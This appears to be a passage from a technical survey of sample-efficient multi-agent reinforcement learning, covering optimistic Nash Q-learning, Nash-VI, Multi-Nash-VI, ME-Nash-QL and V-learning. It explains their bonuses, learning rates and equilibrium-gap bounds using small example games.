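The usual way to get this behaviour is to make the learner optimistic, so that each table entry holds roughly the highest value consistent with the data. Untried entries start at $H$, the most an agent can earn in an episode. After $t$ tries, an average of $t$ samples between 0 and $H$ is typically off by around $H/\sqrt{t}$, so the learner adds a bonus of about that size. If the bonus includes a suitable constant and a logarithmic factor, then with high probability all the estimates are above their true values at once.

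With the bonus, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate explores without a separate exploration rule. If the estimate is correct, the agent earns the high reward, and if not, the new data lower the estimate. The bonus halves when the number of visits quadruples, so it can't keep an action's estimate high for long on its own.

For a single agent, upper estimates are enough. No policy's true value exceeds the highest upper estimate, so a policy that earns nearly that much is nearly optimal. This argument fails with several agents, because the returns from play measure only how well the policies do against each other, and an equilibrium also requires that no agent could gain from a deviation nobody has played. The learner therefore also keeps lower estimates, with the bonus subtracted, and uses the difference between the upper and lower estimates to bound the equilibrium gap.

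### Two tables for a zero-sum game

According to *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the first guarantees of this kind appeared in 2020, for two-player zero-sum games. R-max, an algorithm from 2002, also had a guarantee for Markov games, but for a weaker measure of regret that doesn't yield an equilibrium.

A zero-sum game needs only one reward, which player 1 gains and player 2 loses. The upper table $\overline{Q}$ is optimistic for player 1, and the lower table $\underline{Q}$ is optimistic for player 2, who wants the reward to be small. In each stage game, player 1 maximizes $\overline{Q}$ while player 2 minimizes $\underline{Q}$. When the tables differ, this stage game is not zero-sum, even though the underlying game is.

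VI-ULCB, the algorithm that Bai and Jin proposed in 2020, computes a Nash equilibrium of this general-sum stage game, which is a PPAD-hard problem. It needs $H^4S^2A_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Bai and Jin's alternative, which explores first and solves the game afterwards, runs in polynomial time but needs a further factor of $H$ in episodes. In the same year, Xie and colleagues found a way round the hard step, which was to find a CCE of the two tables by linear programming instead. The CCE conditions on the joint distribution $\pi$ now use a different table for each player:

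$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\overline{Q}(a_1, a_2) \ge \max_{a_1'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\overline{Q}(a_1', a_2), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\underline{Q}(a_1, a_2) \le \min_{a_2'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\underline{Q}(a_1, a_2').$$

Matching pennies shows what the two tables do. Player 1 earns 1 if both players show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Suppose the players have tried every pair except (Heads, Heads), and leave out the bonuses:

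| Joint action | Upper table | Lower table | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads, Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every CCE of these two tables, player 1 plays Heads, and player 2 plays Heads with probability $p$ of at least 1/2. The players therefore try the missing pair at least half the time, because its value could be 1, which favors player 1, or 0, which favors player 2. Once they have tried it, the tables agree, and in every CCE both players play Heads and Tails with equal probability, as in the Nash equilibrium.

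The correlated policy is only for training. For the final answer, each player takes its own half of $\pi$, called its marginal, and plays it with private randomness. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the marginals of players 1 and 2, and let $\overline{V}$ and $\underline{V}$ be the averages of the two tables under $\pi$. By the first CCE condition,

$$\overline{V} \;\ge\; \max_{a_1'} \mathbb{E}_{a_2 \sim \nu}\,\overline{Q}(a_1', a_2),$$

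and because $\overline{Q}$ is above the true values, the right-hand side is at least what player 1 could earn with a best response to $\nu$. In the same way, $\underline{V}$ is at most what $\mu$ earns against player 2's best response. So $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$ is at least the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. In the pennies example before the missing try, $\overline{V} - \underline{V} = p$, and this is exactly the sum of the possible gains. Player 1's best response to $\nu$ earns $p$, while player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 by always playing Tails.

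This step fails in general-sum games. The marginals of the fair coin in the concert game, for example, are not an equilibrium.

### Optimistic Nash Q-learning

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, built these two tables into Nash Q-learning. In state $s$ at step $h$, the algorithm does the following:

1. The players draw a joint action $(a_1, a_2)$ from the stored distribution $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
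2. If they have now played this joint action here $t$ times, they update its entry in both tables:

$$\overline{Q}_h \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\overline{Q}_h + \alpha_t\left[r + \overline{V}_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right], \qquad \underline{Q}_h \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\underline{Q}_h + \alpha_t\left[r + \underline{V}_{h+1}(s') - \beta_t\right].$$

3. They compute a CCE of the new tables at $s$, store it as $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, and set $\overline{V}_h(s)$ and $\underline{V}_h(s)$ to the averages of the tables under it.

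Bai and colleagues use the learning rate $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$. A rate of $1/t$ would weight all targets equally, including the earliest ones, which used poor estimates of the next state's value. With $H = 10$, their rate puts about two thirds of the weight on the latest 10 of 100 targets. The entry then depends mostly on the last $t/H$ or so samples, so its error is about $H/\sqrt{t/H}$, and the bonus $\beta_t$ has to be about $\sqrt{H^3/t}$. The rate also limits how much errors grow as they pass from later steps to earlier ones. An error in one target counts at most $1 + 1/H$ times across all later updates, and over $H$ steps these factors multiply to less than 2.72.

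After $K$ episodes, the average gap between $\overline{V}_1(s_1)$ and $\underline{V}_1(s_1)$ over these episodes is at most about $\sqrt{H^5SA_1A_2/K}$. The true equilibrium value lies between them, so about $H^5SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to learn it to within $\varepsilon$.

Even when the value estimate is accurate, the policies from any single episode may do badly against a best response. An entry of $\overline{Q}_h$ averages targets from $t$ visits, each computed with the players' policy for step $h+1$ at the time, so the bound covers a mixture of those old policies. To get a policy with the guarantee, player 1 has to play this mixture. After each step, it looks up the past visits to the joint action just played, draws one at random using the learning-rate weights, and continues with its policy from that episode. Bai and colleagues prove that the two players' mixtures form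 an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after the same number of episodes. But the mixtures depend on history, and the players have to store their policies from all $K$ episodes.

### Nash-VI plans with an estimated model

Liu and colleagues avoid the mixture by estimating the game's transition probabilities. Their algorithm for zero-sum games, optimistic Nash value iteration (Nash-VI), counts how often each joint action led to each next state. Before every episode, it uses these frequencies to compute both tables and all the policies in one backward pass from the last step. The marginals from that pass are Markov policies, and the certificate $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$ applies to them directly. The algorithm outputs the pair from the episode with the smallest certificate.

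Reusing the data in every pass makes the statistics harder. The values it averages come from the same transitions as the frequencies, so chance errors in the two may line up. VI-ULCB guards against this with a bonus large enough for every value function the algorithm might compute, which makes the bonus $\sqrt{S}$ times larger and the bound $S$ times larger. Nash-VI gets rid of this factor by splitting the error. If $\hat{P}$ contains the estimated transition probabilities, $V^*$ the equilibrium values, and $V^{\dagger}$ player 1's best-response values against the current $\nu$, then

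$$(\hat{P} - P)V^{\dagger} = (\hat{P} - P)V^{*} + (\hat{P} - P)(V^{\dagger} - V^{*}).$$

The values $V^*$ don't depend on the data, so an ordinary bonus of about $H/\sqrt{t}$ covers the first part. In the second part, $V^{\dagger} - V^{*}$ is at most $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$, which the algorithm can compute, so it adds a second bonus equal to a constant times $\hat{P}(\overline{V} - \underline{V})/H$. This bonus shrinks to zero as the upper and lower tables converge.

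A further refinement bases the first bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of the value's full range. This reduces the number of episodes Nash-VI needs by a factor of $H$, to $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ once ε is below about $1/S$. Nash-VI also has a regret guarantee, so the policies it plays during training are, on average, close to equilibrium. Nash Q-learning has no such guarantee, and its training policies can be arbitrarily poor.

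### Saving memory

The estimated model stores an entry for every combination of step, state, joint action and next state. With 1,000 states, ten steps and ten actions per player, that is $10^9$ entries, while a Q-table has $10^6$. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, presents ME-Nash-QL, an algorithm that stores only Q-tables and still outputs one Markov policy for each player, which together form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

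ME-Nash-QL keeps the upper and lower tables and the CCE step of Nash Q-learning, but reduces the noise in the targets. It splits the next state's value into a reference value, which it rarely changes, and the difference from that reference. The algorithm can average a fixed reference over all the samples collected, so that estimate is precise. The difference is small, so its estimate has little noise even when only recent samples count. The algorithm fixes the reference early, once the upper and lower values are close enough, and does not change it afterwards.

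ME-Nash-QL has the same bound as Nash-VI, $H^4SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ transitions or $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The two differ in their burn-in, the amount of data needed before the bound applies, which is about $S^3A_1A_2H^4$ transitions for Nash-VI and about $SA_1A_2H^{10}$ for ME-Nash-QL. ME-Nash-QL's burn-in is smaller if there are more than $H^3$ states. With ten steps and ten actions per player, the two burn-ins are equal at 1,000 states, where both are $10^{15}$ transitions, so neither bound is much use for games that anyone would solve with a table. Go does have more than $H^3$ states, as the paper points out, but a table for it would be too large to store.

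### Multi-Nash-VI

For general-sum games, Liu and colleagues extend the planning approach to any number of agents, each with its own upper and lower tables. The algorithm, Multi-Nash-VI, can look for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE, depending on which stage-game solver it uses. All upper entries start at $H$ and all lower entries at 0. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Work backwards from step $H$ to step 1. For every state $s$ and every joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ that the agents have already tried there $t$ times, compute for each agent $i$

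$$\overline{Q}_{i,h}(s, \boldsymbol{a}) = r_{i,h} + \hat{P}_h\overline{V}_{i,h+1} + \beta_t, \qquad \underline{Q}_{i,h}(s, \boldsymbol{a}) = r_{i,h} + \hat{P}_h\underline{V}_{i,h+1} - \beta_t,$$

   and cut the results off at $H$ and 0. The bonus $\beta_t$ is about $\sqrt{SH^2/t}$.
2. Before moving on to the previous step, give the agents' upper tables at each state to the solver. Store the joint distribution it returns as $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, and set $\overline{V}_{i,h}(s)$ and $\underline{V}_{i,h}(s)$ to the averages of agent $i$'s tables under it.
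3. At the starting state, take the largest difference $\overline{V}_{i,1}(s_1) - \underline{V}_{i,1}(s_1)$ over all agents. This is the certified gap of $\pi$. If it is the smallest so far, save $\pi$.
4. Play $\pi$ for one episode and update the counts and the estimated transition probabilities.

After the last episode, the algorithm outputs the saved policy.

The certified gap is an upper bound on the true equilibrium gap. The solver returns an equilibrium of the upper tables, so $\overline{V}_i$ is at least what agent $i$ could get by deviating in those tables, which are above the true values. The lower tables bound from below what agent $i$ earns if everyone follows $\pi$, whereas in the zero-sum case they bounded what a policy earns against a best-responding opponent. The algorithm can compute the certificate from its tables, but it can't measure the true gap by watching the agents,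 since they never play the deviations.

Unlike Nash Q-learning, Multi-Nash-VI makes no assumptions about the stage games, and it still works if the solver switches between equilibria. In the example game, a solver that alternates between Bach and Stravinsky can leave Nash Q-learning with an average of the two values for entering. Multi-Nash-VI avoids this by planning from scratch, so the value at step 1 always comes from the policy just chosen for step 2 in the same pass. The equilibrium it outputs is still a matter of chance and may be a bad one.

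The bonuses are very conservative. The example game has three states and two steps, so after the agents have tried each relevant joint action $t$ times, the certified gap is about $4\sqrt{12/t}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 19,000 tries of each joint action. But nothing in this game is random, so trying each one once would be enough to learn the game exactly.

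### Where the factors come from

Multi-Nash-VI needs

$$\frac{H^4S^2\prod_{i=1}^m A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes}$$

to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE. To see why, add up the certified gaps of all $K$ episodes. Apart from random noise that matters less, the gap in one episode is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses that the agents come across at its $H$ steps. A joint action that the agents try $n$ times at some state and step contributes bonuses proportional to $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is at most $2\sqrt{n}$. The total is largest if the agents spread their $KH$ visits evenly over all $HS\prod A_i$ entries. The average gap is then at most about

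$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \sqrt{SH^2} \cdot \sqrt{HS\textstyle\prod A_i \cdot KH} \;=\; H^2S\sqrt{\frac{\prod A_i}{K}}.$$

The saved policy has the smallest certified gap, which is no larger than the average. Setting the average to ε and solving for $K$ gives the bound.

Two of the four factors of $H$ come from the bonus, since values can be as large as $H$ and the bonus enters squared. Another comes from keeping a separate table for each step, and the last from adding a bonus at each of the $H$ steps of an episode. One factor of $S$ comes from the tables having a row for each state. The other comes from the $\sqrt{S}$ in the bonus, which Nash-VI removes. Liu and colleagues note that neither Nash-VI's second bonus nor the variance-based one carries over to general-sum games. The obstacle seems to be that the split needs a fixed $V^*$, and a general-sum game has no single equilibrium value.

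The December 2025 paper also states a bound of $H^3S\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a multi-agent extension of ME-Nash-QL. This is better by a factor of $HS$, but it still contains the product of the players' action counts.

### Samples and computation

The bound is the same for all three kinds of equilibrium because it counts only episodes, not the computation the solver needs. With a CE or CCE solver, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the tables, but with a Nash solver it must solve $SH$ PPAD-hard problems before every episode. The bound therefore guarantees that a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game can be found in as many episodes as it allows for a CCE, but not that it can be computed efficiently.

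Liu and colleagues also separate exploration from equilibrium computation completely. Their Multi-VI-Zero explores without using the rewards or calling an equilibrium solver. It keeps one table of how uncertain each joint action still is, including the uncertainty at later steps, and always plays the most uncertain one. After about as many episodes as Multi-Nash-VI needs, the estimated model is good enough that every Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of the real game, and likewise for CEs and CCEs. The estimated game then has to be solved only once. The same data can also be used for other reward functions, and the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

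### Why the product stays

All of these algorithms keep a separate estimate for each joint action, because the reward and the next state can be different for each one. An episode tries only one joint action at a given step, so with ten agents and ten actions each, it takes at least $10^{10}$ episodes to try every joint action once in a single state at a single step. Jin and colleagues call this exponential growth in the number of agents the "curse of multiagents". Better bonuses and averaging reduce the powers of $H$ and $S$ in the bounds but do not remove this growth. Liu and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, learners that explore without seeing rewards cannot avoid the dependence on the number of joint actions.

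An agent can choose its own action with much less information than a joint-action table contains. With ten actions, it needs ten numbers, the average result of each action against the other agents' current policies. But these averages become outdated whenever the others change their policies, which is the problem joint-action tables were meant to solve.

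## V-learning: one value per state and a bandit for each agent

Adversarial bandit algorithms choose repeatedly from a fixed set of actions, observe only the loss of the action taken, and keep regret low however the losses change. V-learning gives each agent one such algorithm for every state and step. A table with one value per state connects the steps, and no agent stores anything about joint actions.

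### Low regret leads to a CCE

The idea comes from agents who play the same one-shot game over and over. In round $t$ of $T$, each agent $i$ draws its action from a distribution $\pi_i^t$, independently of the others. Its external regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_i = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r_i(a_i', \pi_{-i}^t) - r_i(\pi^t) \right],$$

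where $r_i$ now stands for the expected payoff. Let $\sigma$ be the average of the joint play, which means picking one of the $T$ rounds at random and playing everyone's distributions from that round. If agent $i$ deviates from $\sigma$ to a fixed action $a_i'$, its expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a} \sim \sigma}\left[ r_i(a_i', \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}) - r_i(\boldsymbol{a}) \right] = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r_i(a_i', \pi_{-i}^t) - r_i(\pi^t) \right] \le \frac{R_i}{T}.$$

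So if every agent's regret per round is at most ε, then $\sigma$ is an ε-approximate CCE. This follows directly because regret and CCE both compare the agent's payoff with that of one fixed alternative, which the agent picks without hearing any recommendation.

The agents' average play over the rounds is usually correlated, although they randomize independently within each round. If both concert-goers play Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even rounds, their average play puts probability 1/2 on both choosing Bach and 1/2 on both choosing Stravinsky.

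With $A$ actions per agent, good bandit algorithms have a regret per round of about $\sqrt{A/T}$ after $T$ rounds. About $A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are therefore enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of agents. For example, ten agents with ten actions each need about 1,000 rounds for an error of 0.1, although the game has ten billion joint actions.

In principle, this also works for Markov games if each agent treats a complete deterministic policy as a single action and chooses one before every episode. But with only ten states, ten steps and two actions, an agent has $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$. Some algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, but they keep a weight for each option. According to Jin and colleagues, no computationally efficient algorithm guarantees low regret in Markov games when the other agents may change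 their policies in any way between episodes.

V-learning only aims for low regret at each state and step separately, so an agent chooses among $A_i$ actions at a time. The difficulty is then deciding what loss to give each bandit.

### The algorithm

Before the first episode, each agent sets $V_h(s) = H + 1 - h$ for every state $s$ and step $h$. This is the most it could still earn from there. It also sets the visit count $N_h(s)$ to zero and the policy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ to uniform, and starts a separate bandit algorithm for each pair $(s, h)$. When play reaches state $s$ at step $h$, the agent does the following:

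1. It draws an action $a$ from $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ and observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It adds 1 to $N_h(s)$ and calls the result $t$.
3. It updates a running estimate of the state's value, with learning rate $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ and bonus $\beta_t$:

$$\tilde{V}_h(s) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_t)\,\tilde{V}_h(s) + \alpha_t \left[ r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t \right].$$

4. It caps the estimate at the most it could earn, $V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\{H + 1 - h,\ \tilde{V}_h(s)\}$.
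5. It gives the bandit for $(s, h)$ the action $a$ and the loss

$$\frac{H - r - V_{h+1}(s')}{H},$$

   and the bandit returns a new policy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$.

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the action earned a high reward or led to a state with a high value. The target in step 3 averages what the agent earned with the actions it took, without taking a maximum or solving for an equilibrium. The method relies on the bandit to choose good actions.

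The bonus is about $\sqrt{H^3A_i/t}$. In Q-learning, a bonus of about $\sqrt{H^3/t}$ is enough, because $t$ counts the visits to a single action. In V-learning, all the actions in a state share one count, so each has been tried only $t/A_i$ times on average. The bonus raises the estimated values of rarely visited states, which leads the agents to them, and the bandits explore the actions within each state.

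An agent needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and it never communicates with the other agents during training. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, Mao and Başar also assume that agents don't know how many others there are, or even that others exist. However, the bonus in Jin and colleagues' theorem includes a logarithm of the number of agents, so setting it requires a rough upper limit on that number.

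With 1,000 states, ten steps and ten actions, an agent stores 10,000 values and 100,000 action probabilities, plus the counts and the bandits' totals. These numbers don't depend on the number of agents. Each agent must also keep its old policies, because the final equilibrium is a mixture of them.

An agent can keep one value per state instead of a joint-action table because it needs only the table's average over the other agents' actions, which it can estimate directly. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) proves that for its own learning method, which averages over the other agents' policies instead of sampling, updating a value per state is equivalent to updating a full table of Q-values.

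### Why later visits count more

After $t$ visits, the estimate is a weighted average of $t$ targets. The weight of the $n$th visit is

$$\alpha_t^n = \alpha_n (1 - \alpha_{n+1})(1 - \alpha_{n+2}) \cdots (1 - \alpha_t).$$

With $H = 2$, the first three learning rates are 1, 3/4 and 3/5. The third visit therefore has weight 3/5, the second has 3/4 × 2/5 = 3/10, and the first has 1 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10.

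Optimistic Nash Q-learning uses the same rate. This bases the estimate on roughly the last $1/H$ of the visits, because the early targets used poor values for the next step. In V-learning, the early targets also came from policies that all the agents have since changed.

As in Nash Q-learning, the learning rate also limits the total effect of any one error. With each visit, the weight of the first target in the estimate falls from 1 to 1/4, 1/10, 1/20, 1/35 and so on. However long training lasts, these weights add up to at most 3/2, or $1 + 1/H$. If all targets were weighted equally, the first target's weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum would grow without limit.

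### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Any bandit algorithm with low enough regret works in step 5. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularized-leader, which plays the distribution that minimizes estimated past loss plus a penalty for being far from uniform. The penalty stops the agent from committing to an action that has done well only by luck.

The agent sees a loss only for the action it took, so the algorithm has to estimate the rest. If it took action $a$ on visit $n$ with probability $\pi^n(a)$ and saw the loss $\ell$, its estimates for that visit are

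$$\hat{\ell}_n(a) = \frac{\ell}{\pi^n(a) + \gamma_n}, \qquad \hat{\ell}_n(b) = 0 \text{ for every other action } b.$$

Dividing by the probability makes up for the visits on which the agent doesn't take the action and records nothing. The small number $\gamma_n$ keeps the estimate from exploding when an unlikely action comes up, at the price of making it slightly too low on average. After $t$ visits, the new policy is

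$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\left( -\frac{\eta_t}{\alpha_t} \sum_{n=1}^{t} \alpha_t^n\, \hat{\ell}_n(a) \right), \qquad \eta_t = \gamma_t = \sqrt{\frac{H \log A_i}{A_i\, t}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_t^n$ are the same as in the value estimate, so the bandit also forgets old visits.

The second state of the example game shows both updates at work. With the payoffs halved, player 1 gets 1 when both play Bach, 1/2 when both play Stravinsky, and 0 when they mismatch. No step follows, so the loss is $(2 - r)/2$. Suppose that the players match on Bach, then mismatch, then match on Stravinsky:

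| Visit | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward | Player 1's loss | Player 1's value estimate, without bonus | Player 1's new probability of Bach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bach | Bach | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Bach | Stravinsky | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Stravinsky | Stravinsky | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 0.51 |

The estimate of 2/5 is 1/10 × 1 + 3/10 × 0 + 3/5 × 1/2. Player 2's estimate after the same three visits is higher, at 13/20, because its best outcome came last.

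Player 1's probability of playing Bach drops from 0.50 to 0.42 even though Bach has just earned it the highest payoff in the game. Every loss estimate is zero or positive, and only the action just taken gets a positive one, so taking an action always lowers its probability at first. Over many visits this evens out, because actions with larger losses accumulate more estimated loss.

These value estimates leave out the bonus. Even if its constant and logarithm were both 1, the bonuses would add at least $4/\sqrt{t}$ to the estimate after $t$ visits, which would keep $V_2$ at its cap of 1 for at least the first 16 visits.

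This affects player 1's first move. Stopping pays 5/8 after halving, and the empty final state that follows also starts with a value of 1. Stopping therefore has an initial loss of 3/16, compared with 1/2 for entering. As player 1 keeps stopping, the empty state's value falls towards 0 and the loss from stopping rises towards 11/16. Entering then looks better, and the players learn about the second state.

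### From regret to a bound on the equilibrium gap

After all agents run V-learning for $K$ episodes, the output policy mixes the policies they used during those episodes. Starting from step $h$ of episode $k$, the agents look up the $t$ earlier visits to the current state and use a shared seed to draw visit $n$ with probability $\alpha_t^n$. Each agent plays the policy it used on that visit, which occurred in episode $k_n$. The agents then repeat the procedure at the next step, using the records as they stood in episode $k_n$. This mixture is provably an approximate CCE. The simpler average, which plays one old episode's policies from start to finish, has no such guarantee.

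**The bandits' regret.** For one agent at one state and step, the expected loss of an action depends on the others' current policies and on the agent's own values for the next step. Both change between visits. The bandit's guarantee covers this because it makes no assumption about how the losses arise. Its regret, weighted by $\alpha_t^n$, is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha_t \log A}{\eta_t} + A\eta_t + A\gamma_t + \sqrt{\frac{H}{t}}.$$

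The first term comes from moving slowly away from the uniform distribution, the second from the noise in the loss estimates, the third from their bias, and the last from chance. A higher $\eta_t$ lowers the first term and raises the second. With $\eta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ as above, the first three are each about $\sqrt{HA/t}$, ignoring the logarithm. Equal weights would give $\sqrt{A/t}$; the extra $\sqrt{H}$ comes from relying on the last $t/H$ visits. The losses were divided by $H$, so in units of reward the regret is $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$.

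**Values that are high enough.** With high probability, every agent's $V_h(s)$ is at least what that agent could earn from there by a best response to the others' half of the output policy. The proof works backwards from the last step. The estimate $\tilde{V}_h(s)$ is a weighted average of sampled rewards and next values, plus bonuses. The samples differ from their expected values by at most about $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, and the bandit falls short of the best fixed action by at most $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$. The bonuses are large enough to cover both, so

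$$V_{i,h}(s) \;\ge\; \max_{a_i'} \sum_{n=1}^{t} \alpha_t^n\, \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}^{k_n}} \left[ r_{i,h}(s, a_i', \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}) + V_{i,h+1}^{k_n}(s') \right],$$

where the values on the right date from episode $k_n$, and by the previous stage of the argument they are already high enough.

The others' policies from step $h$ onwards all depend on which visit the seed drew. A deviating agent doesn't see the draw, so its best response may use the whole history to guess it. Telling the agent the draw as soon as step $h$ is over can only raise its best payoff, since it can then fit the rest of its policy to the draw. Even with this help, its payoff is at most the right-hand side above, so the bound also holds without the help.

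**The recursion.** For the other side, the proof defines lower estimates $\underline{V}$ with the same updates but with the bonuses subtracted. These are at most what the agents actually earn when everyone follows the output policy. The agents never compute them. The difference $V - \underline{V}$ at the start is therefore at least the equilibrium gap. Let $\delta_h^k$ be the largest such difference over all agents, at the state that episode $k$ reached at step $h$. It consists of the bonuses plus a weighted average of the differences at step $h+1$ from earlier episodes. Let $D_h$ be the sum of $\delta_h^k$ over all $K$ episodes. Then, up to constants in the last term,

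$$D_h \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{1}{H}\right) D_{h+1} + HS + \sum_{k} \sqrt{\frac{H^3A}{n_h^k}},$$

where $n_h^k$ is the number of earlier visits to that state at that step, and the last sum leaves out first visits. The first visits cost at most $H$ for each of $S$ states, which gives the term $HS$. The factor $1 + 1/H$ is the cap on the total weight of one error, and over $H$ steps it compounds to less than 2.72, as in Nash Q-learning. With a growth factor of 2, an error at the last of ten steps could count about 500 times over.

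**The sum over visits.** As for Multi-Nash-VI, the sum is largest when the agents spread their visits evenly. At each step they make $K$ visits to $S$ states, so the terms $1/\sqrt{n}$ add up to at most $2\sqrt{SK}$. Each step therefore contributes about $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, and all $H$ steps together contribute $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$. The output policy starts from a random episode, so its gap is at most the average over the $K$ episodes, or about

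$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA}{K}}.$$

Setting this to ε gives the bound that Jin and colleagues prove for a CCE of a general-sum game with any number of agents:

$$K = \frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes}.$$

The induction starts from the last step, which discounted games don't have. For these games, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) show in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that if End of the Line takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent learners reach a CCE with an error that shrinks polynomially.

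### What the bound depends on

Four of the five factors of $H$ have the same sources as the four in Multi-Nash-VI's bound. Two come from the size of the values, one from estimating each step separately, and one from adding up the bonuses of $H$ steps. The fifth comes from the weights, which make the estimates depend on only the last $1/H$ of the visits. $A$ appears because an agent's visits to a state are divided among its actions. $S$ appears only once because the agents don't estimate transition probabilities.

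The number of agents enters the bound only through a logarithm, because the guarantees have to hold for all agents at once. With ten agents, ten actions each, ten steps per episode, 100 states, $10^8$ episodes and a failure probability of 1%, the logarithm is about 35. Increasing the number of agents to 1,000 raises it to about 39.

| | Multi-Nash-VI | V-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes for an approximate CCE | $H^4S^2\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
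| The ten-agent case, with ε = 1 | $10^{18}$ | $10^8$ |
| Work at each step of play | Planning over all joint actions between episodes | One value update and one bandit update |
| What agents share while training | Everything | Nothing beyond the state |

With few agents, the joint-action approach can still have the better bound. The multi-agent extension of ME-Nash-QL needs $H^3S\prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which equals V-learning's bound when the action counts of all agents except the one with the most actions multiply to $H^2$. With ten steps per episode and ten actions per agent, the two bounds are equal for three agents. The joint-action bound is ten times smaller for two agents and ten times larger for four.

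V-learning's bound exceeds the known lower bound of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ by a factor of $H^2$. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to the learning rate and suggest that a sharper regret bound, based on the size of the losses the bandit incurs, might remove the other.

V-learning also avoids Nash Q-learning's equilibrium-selection problem. It uses no solver that could return Bach to one player and Stravinsky to the other, and a state's value is always an average of what the agents received there. But the agents cannot control which CCE they reach. In the example game, it may be one in which player 1 nearly always stops.

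### Three versions in one month

Three groups published results of this kind in October 2021. Bai, Jin and Yu had introduced V-learning in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games.

| | Bandit algorithm | Episodes for an approximate CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any with low weighted regret, such as follow-the-regularized-leader | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Song, Mei and Bai | Follow-the-regularized-leader | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^4S/\varepsilon$ |
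| Mao and Başar | Stabilized online mirror descent | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

The second term in Song, Mei and Bai's bound hardly matters, because the error can't exceed $H$ and for any smaller error the first term is larger, apart from logarithms. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* attributes its power of $H$ to parameter choices from earlier work on zero-sum games. Mao and Başar use online mirror descent, which adjusts the current policy slightly after each loss. The stabilized version remains reliable when the learning rate changes over time. The rate has to change here because the number of visits to each state isn't known in advance.

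All three results replace the product of the action counts with the largest one, which matters more than the single factor of $H$ by which they differ. Jin and colleagues' version is the most general because its proof uses only the bandit algorithm's regret bound, so a better bandit algorithm would improve the result without changing the rest of the argument.

### Games where rewards depend on an aggregate

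In many games, an agent's reward depends on the others only through a total. A household's electricity bill, for example, depends on its own consumption and on total demand, which sets the price. Markov games with this structure are called aggregative, and two papers from 2026 adapt V-learning to them.

Both build on stage-based V-learning, a 2022 variant that replaces the learning rate with blocks of visits called stages. The agent updates its policy on every visit, but updates a state's value only at the end of a stage, using only that stage's data. Each stage is about $1 + 1/H$ times as long as the one before, so the latest stage again holds roughly the last $1/H$ of the visits. Because the values change less often, the bandits learn from more stable losses.

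Huang, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, use the aggregate only to set the length of the stages. If the aggregate fluctuated a lot during a stage, the next stage is longer, so that the agents collect more data before they update. Their bound is $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for general games. The proof works for any stage lengths within a certain range, so the theorem would be the same if the agents chose lengths in that range at random.

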